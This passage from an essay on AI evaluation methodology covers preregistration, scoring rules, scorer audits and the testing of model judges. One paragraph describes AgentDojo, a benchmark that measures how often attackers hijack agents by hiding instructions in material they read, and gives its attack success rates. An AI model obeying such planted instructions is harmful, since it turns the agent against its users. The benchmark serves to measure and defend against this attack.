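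Registering many plans in private and reporting only the one that succeeds is a more serious threat. Anyone who had registered all 11 configurations separately could have chosen from three false findings on Grok 4.20 in the food task, and two in the peer-review task. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework does so by making its registrations public after an embargo. A determined researcher could probably still get around both.

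Just waiting for a newer model gives much less protection, because the researcher can search again once it comes out. Four of the six later models could be hacked by at least one configuration. The wait is also short. From a random day in the period studied, the median time until the next eligible model was 10.3 days.

The protocol suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label food diaries. It doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to know whether prompt A or prompt B works better on a particular model, because testing a different model would answer a different question. For that evaluator, sealed test problems serve a similar purpose, as long as nobody has already tried prompts on them.

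### Exploratory research and the meaning of "confirmatory"

Another objection is that most AI research does not test hypotheses, so a tool for protecting hypothesis tests has little to offer it. In *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) agree with the premise, arguing that most empirical work in the field is exploratory but presented as confirmatory. In a typical paper, the inventors of a new method compare it with older ones on datasets they chose themselves, and they know their own method best.

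Researchers have many choices in how they make such comparisons. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for predicting patient survival in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could rank almost anywhere, depending on the datasets, the metric and how the results were combined. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) makes a similar point about statistical methods tested on simulated data, and recommends preregistered protocols as a remedy.

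So the field's exploratory nature is a reason not to require preregistration everywhere, but it doesn't weaken the case for preregistering actual tests. Herrmann and colleagues want more exploration that is openly labelled as such, and more neutral comparisons of existing methods with designs fixed beforehand. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, argue that late studies of established methods tend to gain more from preregistration than early studies of new ones. This seems right, because a researcher who doesn't yet know how a method behaves will have to change the plan repeatedly, and a plan with 20 amendments does little to constrain the study.

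Herrmann and colleagues also raise a problem that preregistration cannot fix. A significance test normally generalises from a random sample to a population, but nobody draws benchmarks at random from a defined population of tasks. They therefore call even careful comparisons in machine learning "rough" confirmatory research. If prompt A beats prompt B in a registered test on 200 word problems, readers can be fairly confident that the evaluator didn't pick the analysis to get that result, but they still don't know whether prompt A would win on another set of problems.

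The word "confirmatory" can hide this difference, because some researchers use it to mean more than an analysis fixed in advance. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, find that definitions from different sciences largely agree on the essentials, including a hypothesis stated in advance and tested on data other than the data that suggested it. For research on methods, they also expect neutrality between the methods, enough datasets and a clear statement of where the result should hold. They treat the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research as a matter of degree. By their standard, an inventor's test of a new method can be mostly exploratory even if every detail was registered in advance.

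Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals that tested methods on real or simulated data. No article called any part of its research exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses. Of the 115 articles, 106 tested a method that they also proposed. Many described their results as "expected", so the researchers probably had predictions but hadn't written them down where a reader could check them. Lange and colleagues suspect that exploratory findings presented as confirmatory are fairly common. Labelling each analysis as exploratory or confirmatory would be an easy improvement, even for researchers who never register anything.

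Preregistration is also difficult when studies reuse public datasets. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) sets out the arguments as a dialogue between a sceptic and a defender. The sceptic points out that few NLP studies collect new data. If registration must come before data collection, each dataset can support only one registered study. If it may come later, researchers can explore the dataset first and register only the hypotheses that look promising. The defender replies that pushing researchers to build new test sets would benefit the field, because too many methods are already tuned to the same benchmarks.

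The defender has a point, but new test sets are expensive, and many evaluators will keep using public ones. They should at least register which results on the dataset they already know, because predicting that a model will do well on a benchmark tests very little if the evaluator has already read the leaderboard.

Søgaard and colleagues also discuss the possibility that, if registered papers carry more prestige, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses and away from open-ended work. Vaccaro answers that researchers remain free to explore and report surprises, as long as they label them. This shows that the rules permit exploratory work, but it doesn't resolve the concern about prestige, which depends on how journals and conferences treat exploratory papers.

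### Vague plans, ignored plans and the evidence from other sciences

A vague plan gives little protection, because the evaluator can wait for the results before filling in the details. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a third party who reads their registration should be able to tell from the eligibility rule whether any new model qualifies. This is a good standard for the rest of a plan too. A stranger with the plan and the raw outputs should include the same records, compute the same scores and run the same test as the evaluator.

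Researchers can ignore even a precise plan, and a registry does not check the finished paper against it, so someone has to compare the two. Kou and colleagues disclosed that they adopted a more favourable test after registering their study of dialects. If they had not, a reader's best chance of noticing would have been to check the registration.

Other sciences have more experience with preregistration. Psychology adopted it widely after large projects failed to reproduce many published findings. Vaccaro summarises the best-known of these projects, in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications found effects about half as large. These figures are evidence of a problem in the literature, but they don't show whether preregistration solves it.

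Comparisons of registered and unregistered research are more relevant. *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023) cites research in which the share of clinical studies with significant positive findings fell from 57% to 8% once researchers had to register their primary hypotheses. Vaccaro cites psychology research that found smaller effects in registered studies, and positive results more often in ordinary papers than in Registered Reports. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

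These differences fit the argument for preregistration, but they have other possible explanations. Researchers who register may test riskier hypotheses, and clinical research may have changed in other ways over the same period. Registered Reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results, so their lower success rate does not show how much of the difference comes from fixing the analysis in advance. A lower rate of positive findings is an improvement only if the missing findings would mostly have been false. The next-model experiment avoids this last uncertainty because its true values were known and every positive finding was an error.

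## Answer rules and the audit of scorers

Preregistration doesn't help if the scorer misreads the answers. Unlike Thomas and colleagues, most evaluators don't know the true result in advance, so they depend on their scorer's output.

### Writing an answer contract

An *answer contract* (a working name, as the field has no standard term) is the set of frozen rules that turn a raw output into a score. The raw output includes the provider's record of why the text ended. The rules assign 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong one, and *invalid* to an output that the evaluator cannot fairly score. Every possible output must get exactly one of these values, and the same output must always get the same value. The estimand specifies whether an invalid output later counts as a failure.

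Suppose one of the 200 word problems asks how many rolls a baker needs to fill 8 boxes with 5 rolls each. Both prompts tell the model to finish with "Answer:" and a number. The contract could work like this:

1. If the text broke off before the model had finished, return invalid.
2. Find every number that follows "Answer:". If there is none, take the last number anywhere in the text, in digits or in words.
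3. Remove currency signs, commas and units.
4. If the text contains no number, or gives different numbers after "Answer:", return 0.
5. Return 1 if the number equals the key, which is 40, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Output | Result | What another reasonable contract could return |
|---|---|---|
| "8 × 5 = 40. Answer: 40" | 1 | 1 |
| "The baker needs forty rolls." | 1 | 0, if following the format is part of the task |
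| "Answer: 40. Answer: 45." | 0 | 1, if only the first answer counts |
| "I can't help with that." | 0 | Invalid, if a filter outside the model wrote it |
| "Each box holds 5 rolls, so 8 boxes" | Invalid | 0, if the limit on length is part of the test |

The alternatives in the last column are defensible, but they measure slightly different things, so the evaluator must choose among them when defining the estimand, before reading any outputs. The order of the steps also matters. Without step 1, the parser would take 8 as the answer from the unfinished text, and a text that happened to break off just after "40" would score 1.

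The scoring function must not take the name of the condition as an input. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) describe 217 records in which a scoring rule treated predictions labelled "terminal" differently on the two sides of a comparison, which produced an effect of about −40 percentage points. The effect was zero when they kept those predictions on both sides or excluded them from both.

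A scoring rule can favour one condition even when it is applied identically to both. Prompt A asks for the working, so its outputs contain many numbers, and the rule "take the last number" will sometimes pick the wrong one. Outputs under prompt B usually contain a single number, so the rule makes this mistake less often. The evaluator should therefore count the scorer's mistakes separately for each prompt.

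### How far the rules can move a score

In the study of compressed models, Singh measured the effect of changing only the parser. The evaluation software for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, applies two extraction filters to the same outputs. The strict filter expects four hash signs followed directly by a number. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, often put a dollar sign before the number, and the strict filter voided 617 of its 1,000 answers. An extractor from Singh's pilot marked 336 of those as correct. Changing the filter raised the reported accuracy on the same outputs from 0.232 to 0.566.

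Singh then compared the two filters on 200 problems. The strict filter marked wrong 91 answers (45.5%) that the other filter marked right, and the reverse never happened. Compressing the same model changed the correctness of 28.7% of answers on average, so the choice of filter had a larger effect than the compression the study set out to examine. The result is exploratory and comes from one small model on one task, so other models may show a much smaller effect.

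A matched comparison can mislead if the answers differ in style between the two conditions. If compression had only made the model stop writing dollar signs, its arithmetic score under the strict filter would have risen sharply. A simple precaution is to publish the share of unreadable answers under each condition, because readers who saw that a filter had voided 62% of a model's answers would want to know why.

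According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an online account of a study of safety scores, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model in late 2024. They all used the same kind of prompt, with eight worked examples, but got different results, which they traced to differences in parsing and output length limits.

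*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether a model's safety scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold, a program that can make several model calls for each question. Gringras preregistered the main study, which covered six models and four benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct gave the model simple tools such as a calculator, and a second scaffold added a critic that reviewed the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent each part to a separate call and merged the replies.

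Across 60,112 scored answers, the share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic differed from direct questions by amounts within the preregistered margin of 2 points. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In the calls that Gringras checked, only 8 of 423 parts still contained the options. The model answered the other parts as open questions, and a final call had to match the replies to options that were missing from the earlier calls. Some of the apparent loss of safety could therefore come from the change of format.

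To measure the effect of format, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each model answered directly and through a different scaffold that kept the whole question together, for a total of 4,400 runs.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
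| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Within each format, the scaffold made almost no difference. In multiple choice, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. The format also changed which model scored highest on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

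This evidence is weaker than that of the main study. Gringras froze the design of the format experiment before collecting its data, but labels the experiment exploratory because the main results had suggested it. The scorers also differed, since a program extracted the multiple-choice letters while a language model judged the open answers. The table therefore compares two combinations of format and scorer, and can't show how much the models' behaviour changed. According to the online account, a lenient judge can't explain the pattern, because MMLU scores fell in the open-ended format. That fall rules out a judge that is lenient about everything, but the judge could still have been lenient about bias and strict about facts.

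The online account also gave a multiple-choice score of 83.0% for BBQ, a gap of 16.2 points. The revised paper gives 94.3% and 4.8 points. That change is bigger than four of the five differences in the table, so readers should use the later figures and be somewhat cautious even with those.

The main study also shows how hard it is to decide which answers are invalid. Gringras counted a multiple-choice answer as wrong if it contained text that the parser couldn't read, and excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the length limit. A response cut off mid-sentence therefore scored 0, while one cut off before any visible text was excluded. With Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct lowers the multiple-choice score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

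### Turning graded results into success or failure

Many agent benchmarks give partial credit, but the two-by-two table for matched pairs requires each result to be scored as 1 or 0. For these benchmarks, the contract also has to define how much progress counts as success.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten office tasks, each divided into checkpoints. Agent X completes four tasks and passes no checkpoints in the rest. Agent Y completes two, passes some checkpoints in seven others, and passes none in the last. If success means completing the task, X scores 40% and Y scores 20%. If any progress counts, X still scores 40% but Y scores 90%. A company that wants to hand over whole tasks should count only completed ones. Someone looking for early signs of a dangerous ability may prefer to count any progress. Either rule is fine if the evaluator chooses it for a reason like these and fixes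 it before the run.

Qin and Tong looked for this kind of dependence in Inspect Evals, a large community collection of AI evaluations. One evaluation they examined was AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. By the published calculation, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Another documented calculation is called "utility-conditional", and its name suggests that it depends on whether the agent also did its ordinary job. It gives 32.0% and 19.7% for the same outcomes, which reverses the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 has the lowest rate under all five calculations they tried.

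Qin and Tong accepted two of the five calculations for their main analysis and classed the other three as disputed, including the two that reverse the order, so the published ranking is fairly secure by their own criteria. In a separate random draw of ten evaluations, they could complete the analysis for three. In all three, the winner depended on choices such as how to give credit or combine results. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Qin and Tong also knew the outcomes when they decided which calculations to accept.

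A binary score also discards information, so it makes sense to publish the graded results next to it. Readers who prefer a different cut-off can then apply it.

### Parseable and scorable outputs

An output is *parseable* if a program can read its structure, and *scorable* if it contains an answer that the scorer can compare with the key. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports a pilot of 70 runs on two stories in which some outputs had only one of these properties. Models had to read a Chinese mystery story with numbered sentences, list the sentences that held key clues, and name the people involved in the crime. They had to reply in JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

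| | Scorable | Not scorable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON, alone or inside other text | 62 | 2 | 64 |
| Invalid JSON | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 67 | 3 | 70 |

Of the 70 replies, 47 followed the format instructions completely. Two replies were valid JSON but listed sentences 207 and 146 of a story with only 134. Five others had broken JSON, but Zou and Xu could still read the choices in the raw text. Requiring full compliance would have excluded 20 usable answers, while accepting any valid JSON would have let in the two with impossible sentence numbers.

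Zou and Xu report format compliance separately from the content scores. This is sensible because a model can be good at solving mysteries and bad at writing JSON, and a combined score would not show whether the content or the format was at fault.

Their decision to exclude the replies with impossible sentence numbers is more debatable. Choosing a wrong sentence in this benchmark carries no penalty beyond using up a place in the quota, so the scorer could have ignored the impossible number and marked the rest. Inventing a sentence is also the model's own error, unlike a dropped connection. But giving those replies a zero would, oddly, have placed them above most of the others, because 28 of the 37 scorable replies to that story had negative totals.

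### How to audit a scorer

A contract describes what the scorer should do. To find out what it actually does, an evaluator can take these steps:

1. Run answers with known scores through it, including right answers in every permitted format and wrong answers that look right.
2. Search the rejected answers for correct ones that the key doesn't cover.
3. Ask people to rescore a random sample of accepted and rejected answers, without showing them the scorer's verdict or the condition.
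4. Find out what happens in a tie, and write the rule down.
5. Run the archived outputs through the frozen scorer again and check that every score comes out the same.

Evaluators can test known answers and ties before the run, on invented or development outputs. The remaining steps are most useful on the real outputs, because nobody can foresee every way a model will phrase an answer.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps on a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The usual scorer runs the model's query and a reference query on one database, and accepts the answer if the results match. A wrong query can match by luck. For example, a search for students over 20 and a search for students aged 20 or over return the same list if nobody is exactly 20. A stricter scorer repeats the comparison on dozens of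 databases and requires a match on all of them.

Liu and colleagues tested the usual scorer on answers known to be wrong. They made small edits to reference queries, such as reversing a comparison, and kept 832 edited queries that gave a different result from the original on at least one database. The scorer accepted 7.0% of them. This kind of test takes little work because a program can produce the wrong answers automatically.

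The stricter scorer also made errors. Two database experts judged the answers of two models without seeing either scorer's verdict. They found errors in 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers the stricter scorer had accepted, and in only 36.8% and 36.3% of those it had rejected. Many questions were ambiguous, and some reference queries were faulty.

Liu and colleagues tested the reference queries in a separate preregistered audit. The experts found defects in 54.8% of the queries that an AI reviewer had flagged as suspect, compared with 20.0% of a control group. From this, they estimated that 17.5% of the benchmark's 508 questions have a defective reference query. They made that estimate after the fact, so it is less secure than the comparison between the groups.

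Developers can tune a system to decline to answer when it is unsure, so that it gives wrong answers to no more than 10% of questions. Liu and colleagues tuned two systems to this target with the usual scorer. Both met it by the scorer's count, but because of the scorer's errors, the true rates were 20.0% and 17.2% by the experts' labels.

Experts labelled both the accepted and the rejected answers for two models and found that the usual scorer understated the risk for both. Checking only the rejected answers would have led to the opposite conclusion. When an AI reviewer relabelled every answer that the stricter scorer had rejected, the usual scorer appeared to overstate the risk for all four models in the study. That check missed the accepted answers that were wrong. People naturally look hardest at rejected answers, because developers hope to find extra points there.

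A scorer can also be biased toward a system that shares its parts. In the study, some confidence measures group candidate queries by the results they return, so they depend on the same databases as the scorer. In all 16 combinations of measure and model, the measure looked better when the scorer ran on the databases used to build that measure. For one model, the measure built on the stricter scorer's databases gained 8.3 points under that scorer, but the interval for the gain under the experts' labels was −1.2 to 4.3. Before comparing two systems, an evaluator should therefore check whether either was built with any part of the scorer.

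The audit also found that ties were broken inconsistently. Each system generated 50 candidate queries, grouped those that returned the same result, and answered with a query from the largest group. In 53 of 12,192 decisions, two or more groups tied for largest. The frozen analysis program sorted the groups by number, but in the archived files the same numbers were sorted as text, which puts 10 before 9. The two methods chose different queries in 51 of the ties, and 27 answers changed between right and wrong. When the researchers recalculated every affected result under the frozen rule, none moved by more than 0.085 points and none changed sign. Ties would be much more common in a study with 5 candidates per question.

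When every model's answer differs from the key, the evaluator should check the key. In the second WORTH story, all 37 scorable replies chose a sentence that describes the central puzzle, a man hanging from a tree with only his own footprints leading up to it. The key gives no credit for that sentence. Zou and Xu explain that they wanted to reward the clues that solve the puzzle, not the one that poses it. That rule is coherent, but it can't be inferred from a prompt that asks only for key clues.

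Some scoring faults become visible only when someone reads the outputs alongside their scores. In Gringras's study, a bug in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a false 48-point gap on factual recall. According to the online account, the scores looked normal enough to pass without a manual check. Gringras also tested the common shortcut of detecting refusals by keyword search. Using it instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

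Nobody can repeat the scoring if the outputs are gone. Rerunning the evaluation produces new outputs, so it can't show whether the old ones were scored correctly. In one frozen version of Inspect Evals, Qin and Tong could reconstruct a published claim for only 14 of the 124 eligible evaluations. For the rest, the most common obstacles were evidence that wasn't linked to the claim and missing results for the systems being compared. Singh examined 16 claims that compressed models match their originals, and none came with the individual outputs for the tasks it relied on.

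### Repairing a frozen scorer

If an audit finds a fault after the run, the evaluator has to repair the scorer while knowing which condition is ahead. In the comparison of two prompts on 180 pairs, prompt A appeared to be the only one to solve 30 of the problems, and prompt B the only one to solve 15. Suppose the scorer rejects every answer with a dollar sign, and so wrongly failed prompt B on 12 of those 30 problems and prompt A on 2 of the 15.

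| Scorer | Only A right | Only B right | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 30 | 15 | 8.3 points | 0.025 |
| Repaired for prompt A only | 30 | 13 | 9.4 points | 0.01 |
| Repaired for both prompts | 18 | 13 | 2.8 points | 0.37 |

An evaluator who checks only prompt A's failures will correct real scoring mistakes but strengthen the apparent evidence for a mostly spurious difference. The repaired scorer therefore has to rescore every output under every condition, including outputs whose scores looked right. It also needs its own hash, an entry in the change log and the same audit as the original.

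The evaluator should then report both results. Which one deserves more weight depends on the fault. If the written contract required removing currency signs and the code failed to do so, the repaired scorer follows the original plan, and its result can more justifiably be called confirmatory. If the contract had no rule about currency signs, the repaired result is exploratory, even though it may well be closer to the truth, because the evaluator changed the rules after seeing the outputs.

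A faulty answer key needs the same treatment, and whoever corrects it should not know which system gave which answer. Corrections help some systems and hurt others, and it's hard for people to judge an ambiguous question fairly when one reading would raise the score of a system they favour.

Rescoring is more complicated when the scorer is a language model, because its verdicts can change even when nobody has repaired anything. Gringras had to rescore about 1,000 responses that the judge had failed on the first time. In a planned check for drift, the new verdicts agreed with the old ones on 98.3% of 10,870 labels. Without such a check, readers couldn't tell the effect of a repair from ordinary variation in the judge.

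An evaluation's questions can test the wrong thing, and changing the scorer cannot fix that. Gringras registered 500 items as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added new sycophancy items in an addendum to the registration and kept the old ones as a control, reported separately from the main results.

If the frozen and repaired scorers lead to different conclusions, as they do in the table above, the evaluator should not claim a confirmed difference between the prompts. The cleanest way to settle the question is to freeze the repaired scorer and run both prompts on new problems.

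## Testing model judges and setting the thresholds of a gate

A program can check whether a model answered "40", but it can't tell which of two explanations is clearer. For questions like that, evaluators often use a second language model as the scorer, called a *model judge*. The audits that suit a scoring program are useful for a judge too, but a judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers, or pick a winner when the answers are identical. It therefore needs gates of its own:

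- **Repeatability:** the same request should get the same verdict.
- **No preference between identical answers:** two copies of one answer should get a tie.
- **Ability to pick the better answer:** when one answer is known to be better, the judge should choose it.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's consistency first, because that needs no human labels, and comparing the judge with people only if it passes. This order saves work, but the comparison with people is essential because a judge that answers "tie" to everything would pass the first two gates perfectly.

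### Two campaigns that stopped at the judge

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to test whether a model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They preregistered gates for the judge in two campaigns. The judge failed in both, so they never ran that test.

In the first campaign, one model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The researchers showed the judge, qwen3.7-plus, between a quarter and all of a solution and read off the probability it gave to the solution being correct. They repeated a tenth of these measurements during the same run and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the judge's probabilities ordered the four solutions each time. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

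In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions in each reply. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte, and counted how often the full ranking was unchanged.

| | First campaign, repeats in the same run | Second campaign, next-day replays |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a reply | 3,312 of 3,312 | 100 of 100 |
| Complete records in the right format | 1,496 of 1,496 | 100 of 100 |
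| Agreement required | median correlation of 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Agreement found | 0.400 | 0.78 |

Every technical check passed, and every field the provider returned about the model stayed constant. A log of successful calls is therefore no evidence that a judge is repeatable.

The two campaigns used 52,988 request attempts, including development work and abandoned runs, but the estimates are based on far less data. The 0.400 is a median over 31 groups of solutions, and the published counts suggest that these came from only eight problems, each shown at four lengths. The 100 replays covered 25 problems. Since 29 of the 31 groups fell below 0.90, the data are sufficient to show that the judge failed, but not to measure its instability precisely. Even if the replays were independent, 78 matches out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 85%.

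### Why the rankings changed

Zhu and Zhang found three mechanisms. The first was a preference for a label. An early version of the judge answered "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, or the other way round, and swapping the labels tended to reverse the ranking (median correlation −0.632). To correct for this, they asked each question with both labelings and averaged the results. The 0.400 comes from that version.

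The second mechanism was that the solutions in most groups differed too little to rank reliably. About 78% of the solutions were correct, and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions. In a typical group, the two closest solutions differed in probability by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while repeating a measurement typically changed the probability by 0.0067, about 20 million times as much. The probabilities were stable enough to pass a separate gate, but the order of near-tied solutions was close to random.

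Averaging more calls would not have made the gate pass. In a simulation of a design with 748,000 calls, it passed in none of 500 attempts. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties, and averaging cannot order equal values. The 0.400 therefore largely results from the chosen problems, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge. A judge that compares clearly different answers could do much better.

The third mechanism was that identical requests got different replies, even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most likely next token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025), finds that this affects hosted models mainly because the load on a server keeps changing, and with it the number of requests the server processes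 together. That number can affect the order of the additions. A difference in the last digits rarely matters unless two options are nearly tied, but Zhu and Zhang's problems produced many near-ties.

Using a fixed version of a model doesn't remove this source of variation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each model ID has fixed weights, but that changes to the surrounding infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

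The choice of measure also affected how stable the judge looked. In the same 100 replays, the whole order matched 78 times, the top choice matched 95 times, and 98.6% of the comparisons between two solutions came out the same way. An evaluator who picked the measure afterwards could have reported a nearly stable judge. But a study that uses only the winner doesn't need all ten positions to match. The gate should test whatever the study will use, and the evaluator should choose that measure before the run.

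### Other days, other providers and a private server

Zhu and Zhang ran a preregistered follow-up to test whether the next-day replays could have differed because something changed overnight. They sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 0.805 between rounds on the same day and 0.800 between rounds on different days, so waiting made no visible difference. A second follow-up over five days gave 0.815 for the same day and 0.810 for different days. Median agreement ranged from 0.780 on the least stable of those days to 0.825 on the most stable, and nothing the researchers recorded could have identified the least stable day in advance.

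They then sent the requests to four providers. Same-day agreement was 0.879 for DeepSeek, 0.850 for OpenAI, 0.775 for Qwen and 0.740 for Mistral. These figures measure repeatability on one ranking task, not which model judges best. Only DeepSeek and OpenAI returned a "fingerprint" that identifies the server's configuration, and it was little help in predicting whether replies would agree. DeepSeek's stayed constant while about one in eight rankings changed. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and replies with the same value agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

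An evaluator can avoid shared servers by running an open model privately. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode meant to make outputs independent of batch size. With this mode on and the server otherwise idle, disagreement among well-formed replies was 1.28%. With eight other streams of requests running, it rose to 10.75%, about the level of the shared services. This test of one model on one machine shows that load can cause instability of this size, but not that load caused it at the four providers.

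Such modes also slow the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a similar feature in another serving program. That may be acceptable for an evaluation, but the evaluator still has to measure repeatability under the load of the real run.

### Identical answers and better answers

A model judge that gives the same verdict every time can still favor one of two identical answers. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, using 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public collection in which each prompt has a preferred answer and rejected ones. The judge compared each preferred answer with an exact copy of that answer and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length.

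Two judges each compared answers under two instructions. The neutral instruction was to select the better answer, and the strict instruction was to select an answer only if it had a material advantage. Both allowed ties. Allowing ties matters because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that forcing a judge to choose between two answers makes them seem different when they aren't.

Neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other, under either instruction. That doesn't prove a rate of zero. If a judge's true rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no preference in 102 pairs is (1 − p)¹⁰². The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

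1 − 0.05^(1/102) = 0.029

The first gate required a bound no higher than 0.05, so all four combinations passed. The second gate required the lower 95% bound on the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the preferred answer to be at least 0.75. Wrong choices, ties and invalid outputs all counted as failures.

| Judge and instruction | Preferences between copies | Upper bound | Preferred answer picked | Lower bound |
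|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 0.029 | 82.4% | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 0.029 | 58.8% | 0.539 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 0.029 | 87.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 0.029 | 79.4% | 0.745 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral (later test) | 2 of 102 | 0.060 | 89.2% | 0.853 |

Both judges failed the second gate under the strict instruction, although Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only 0.005. The judge in the last row instead picked the preferred answer reliably but failed the gate on copies. It showed a preference in two of 102 pairs, or about 2%. Its true rate may well be below 5%, but two preferences are too many to establish that with 102 pairs.

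A judge that answers "tie" more readily does better on copies but worse on answers that really differ, so passing one gate doesn't imply passing the other. Under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B's ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Whether that makes it a worse judge depends on the penalty for a tie. If a wrong choice has a penalty of 1 and the single invalid output counts as wrong, the strict instruction is better whenever the penalty for a tie is less than about 0.27. An evaluator who can send ties to a person might prefer the strict instruction. Usami and colleagues describe their cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.75 as working rules for their own study, and other evaluators shouldn't copy them without considering such penalties.

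A judge can pass on the whole set but fail on part of it. In a larger test with 485 prompts, another judge passed both gates under both instructions. Under the strict instruction, it picked the preferred answer in 79.7% of all comparisons but in only 37.7% of those about following precise instructions, so someone evaluating that skill should not rely on the overall pass. Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary copies but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank texts, so it picked a winner in 67% of all pairs. This pooled rate is irrelevant if the judge never receives blank answers.

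Adding known errors to correct answers can show what kinds of mistakes a judge notices. Zhu and Zhang inserted arithmetic slips of known size into correct solutions and collected 3,060 comparisons. In every range of error sizes, the judge ranked the correct solution above the faulty one at least 76% of the time. But larger errors were not reliably easier to spot, so the judge's rankings were a poor guide to how wrong a solution was. For one type of slip, the judge got only 12 of 36 comparisons right when the errors were at their largest.

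### Calculating the chance of passing

Zhu and Zhang set their failed thresholds without first measuring what the judge could do. They now recommend running a pilot, then calculating how often good and bad judges would pass, and only then freezing the thresholds.

Suppose an evaluator plans to test a judge with 100 calls and allow at most one invalid output. The evaluator would be happy with a judge that produces invalid output 0.5% of the time, but not with one that does so 3% of the time. If p is the true rate and the calls are independent, the chance of passing is the chance of no invalid outputs plus the chance of exactly one:

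(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹

The good judge (p = 0.005) passes the gate with probability 0.606 + 0.304, or 91%. The bad judge (p = 0.03) passes with probability 0.048 + 0.147, or 19%. Zhu and Zhang suggest that a healthy instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%, so this gate admits the bad judge too often.

| Calls | Invalid outputs allowed | Judge with a 0.5% rate passes | Judge with a 3% rate passes |
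|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 61% | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 91% | 19% |
| 200 | 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 300 | 3 | 93% | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | over 99.9% | 92% |

Allowing no invalid outputs in 100 calls keeps the bad judge out but rejects the good one 39% of the time. With 200 calls and two invalid outputs allowed, the gate meets both of Zhu and Zhang's targets, although the permitted share of invalid outputs is still 1%. Making more calls separates the two judges better, whereas changing the limit on the same 100 calls reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

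The whole procedure could go like this:

1. From the purpose of the study, decide which rates are acceptable and which are not.
2. Run a pilot on separate items, with the same provider, settings and load as the real run.
3. Estimate the noise, including how often repeated requests get different verdicts.
4. Calculate the chance of passing for an acceptable judge and an unacceptable one, and adjust the number of calls and the limit until both chances are satisfactory.
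5. Freeze the gate, along with the calculation behind it.

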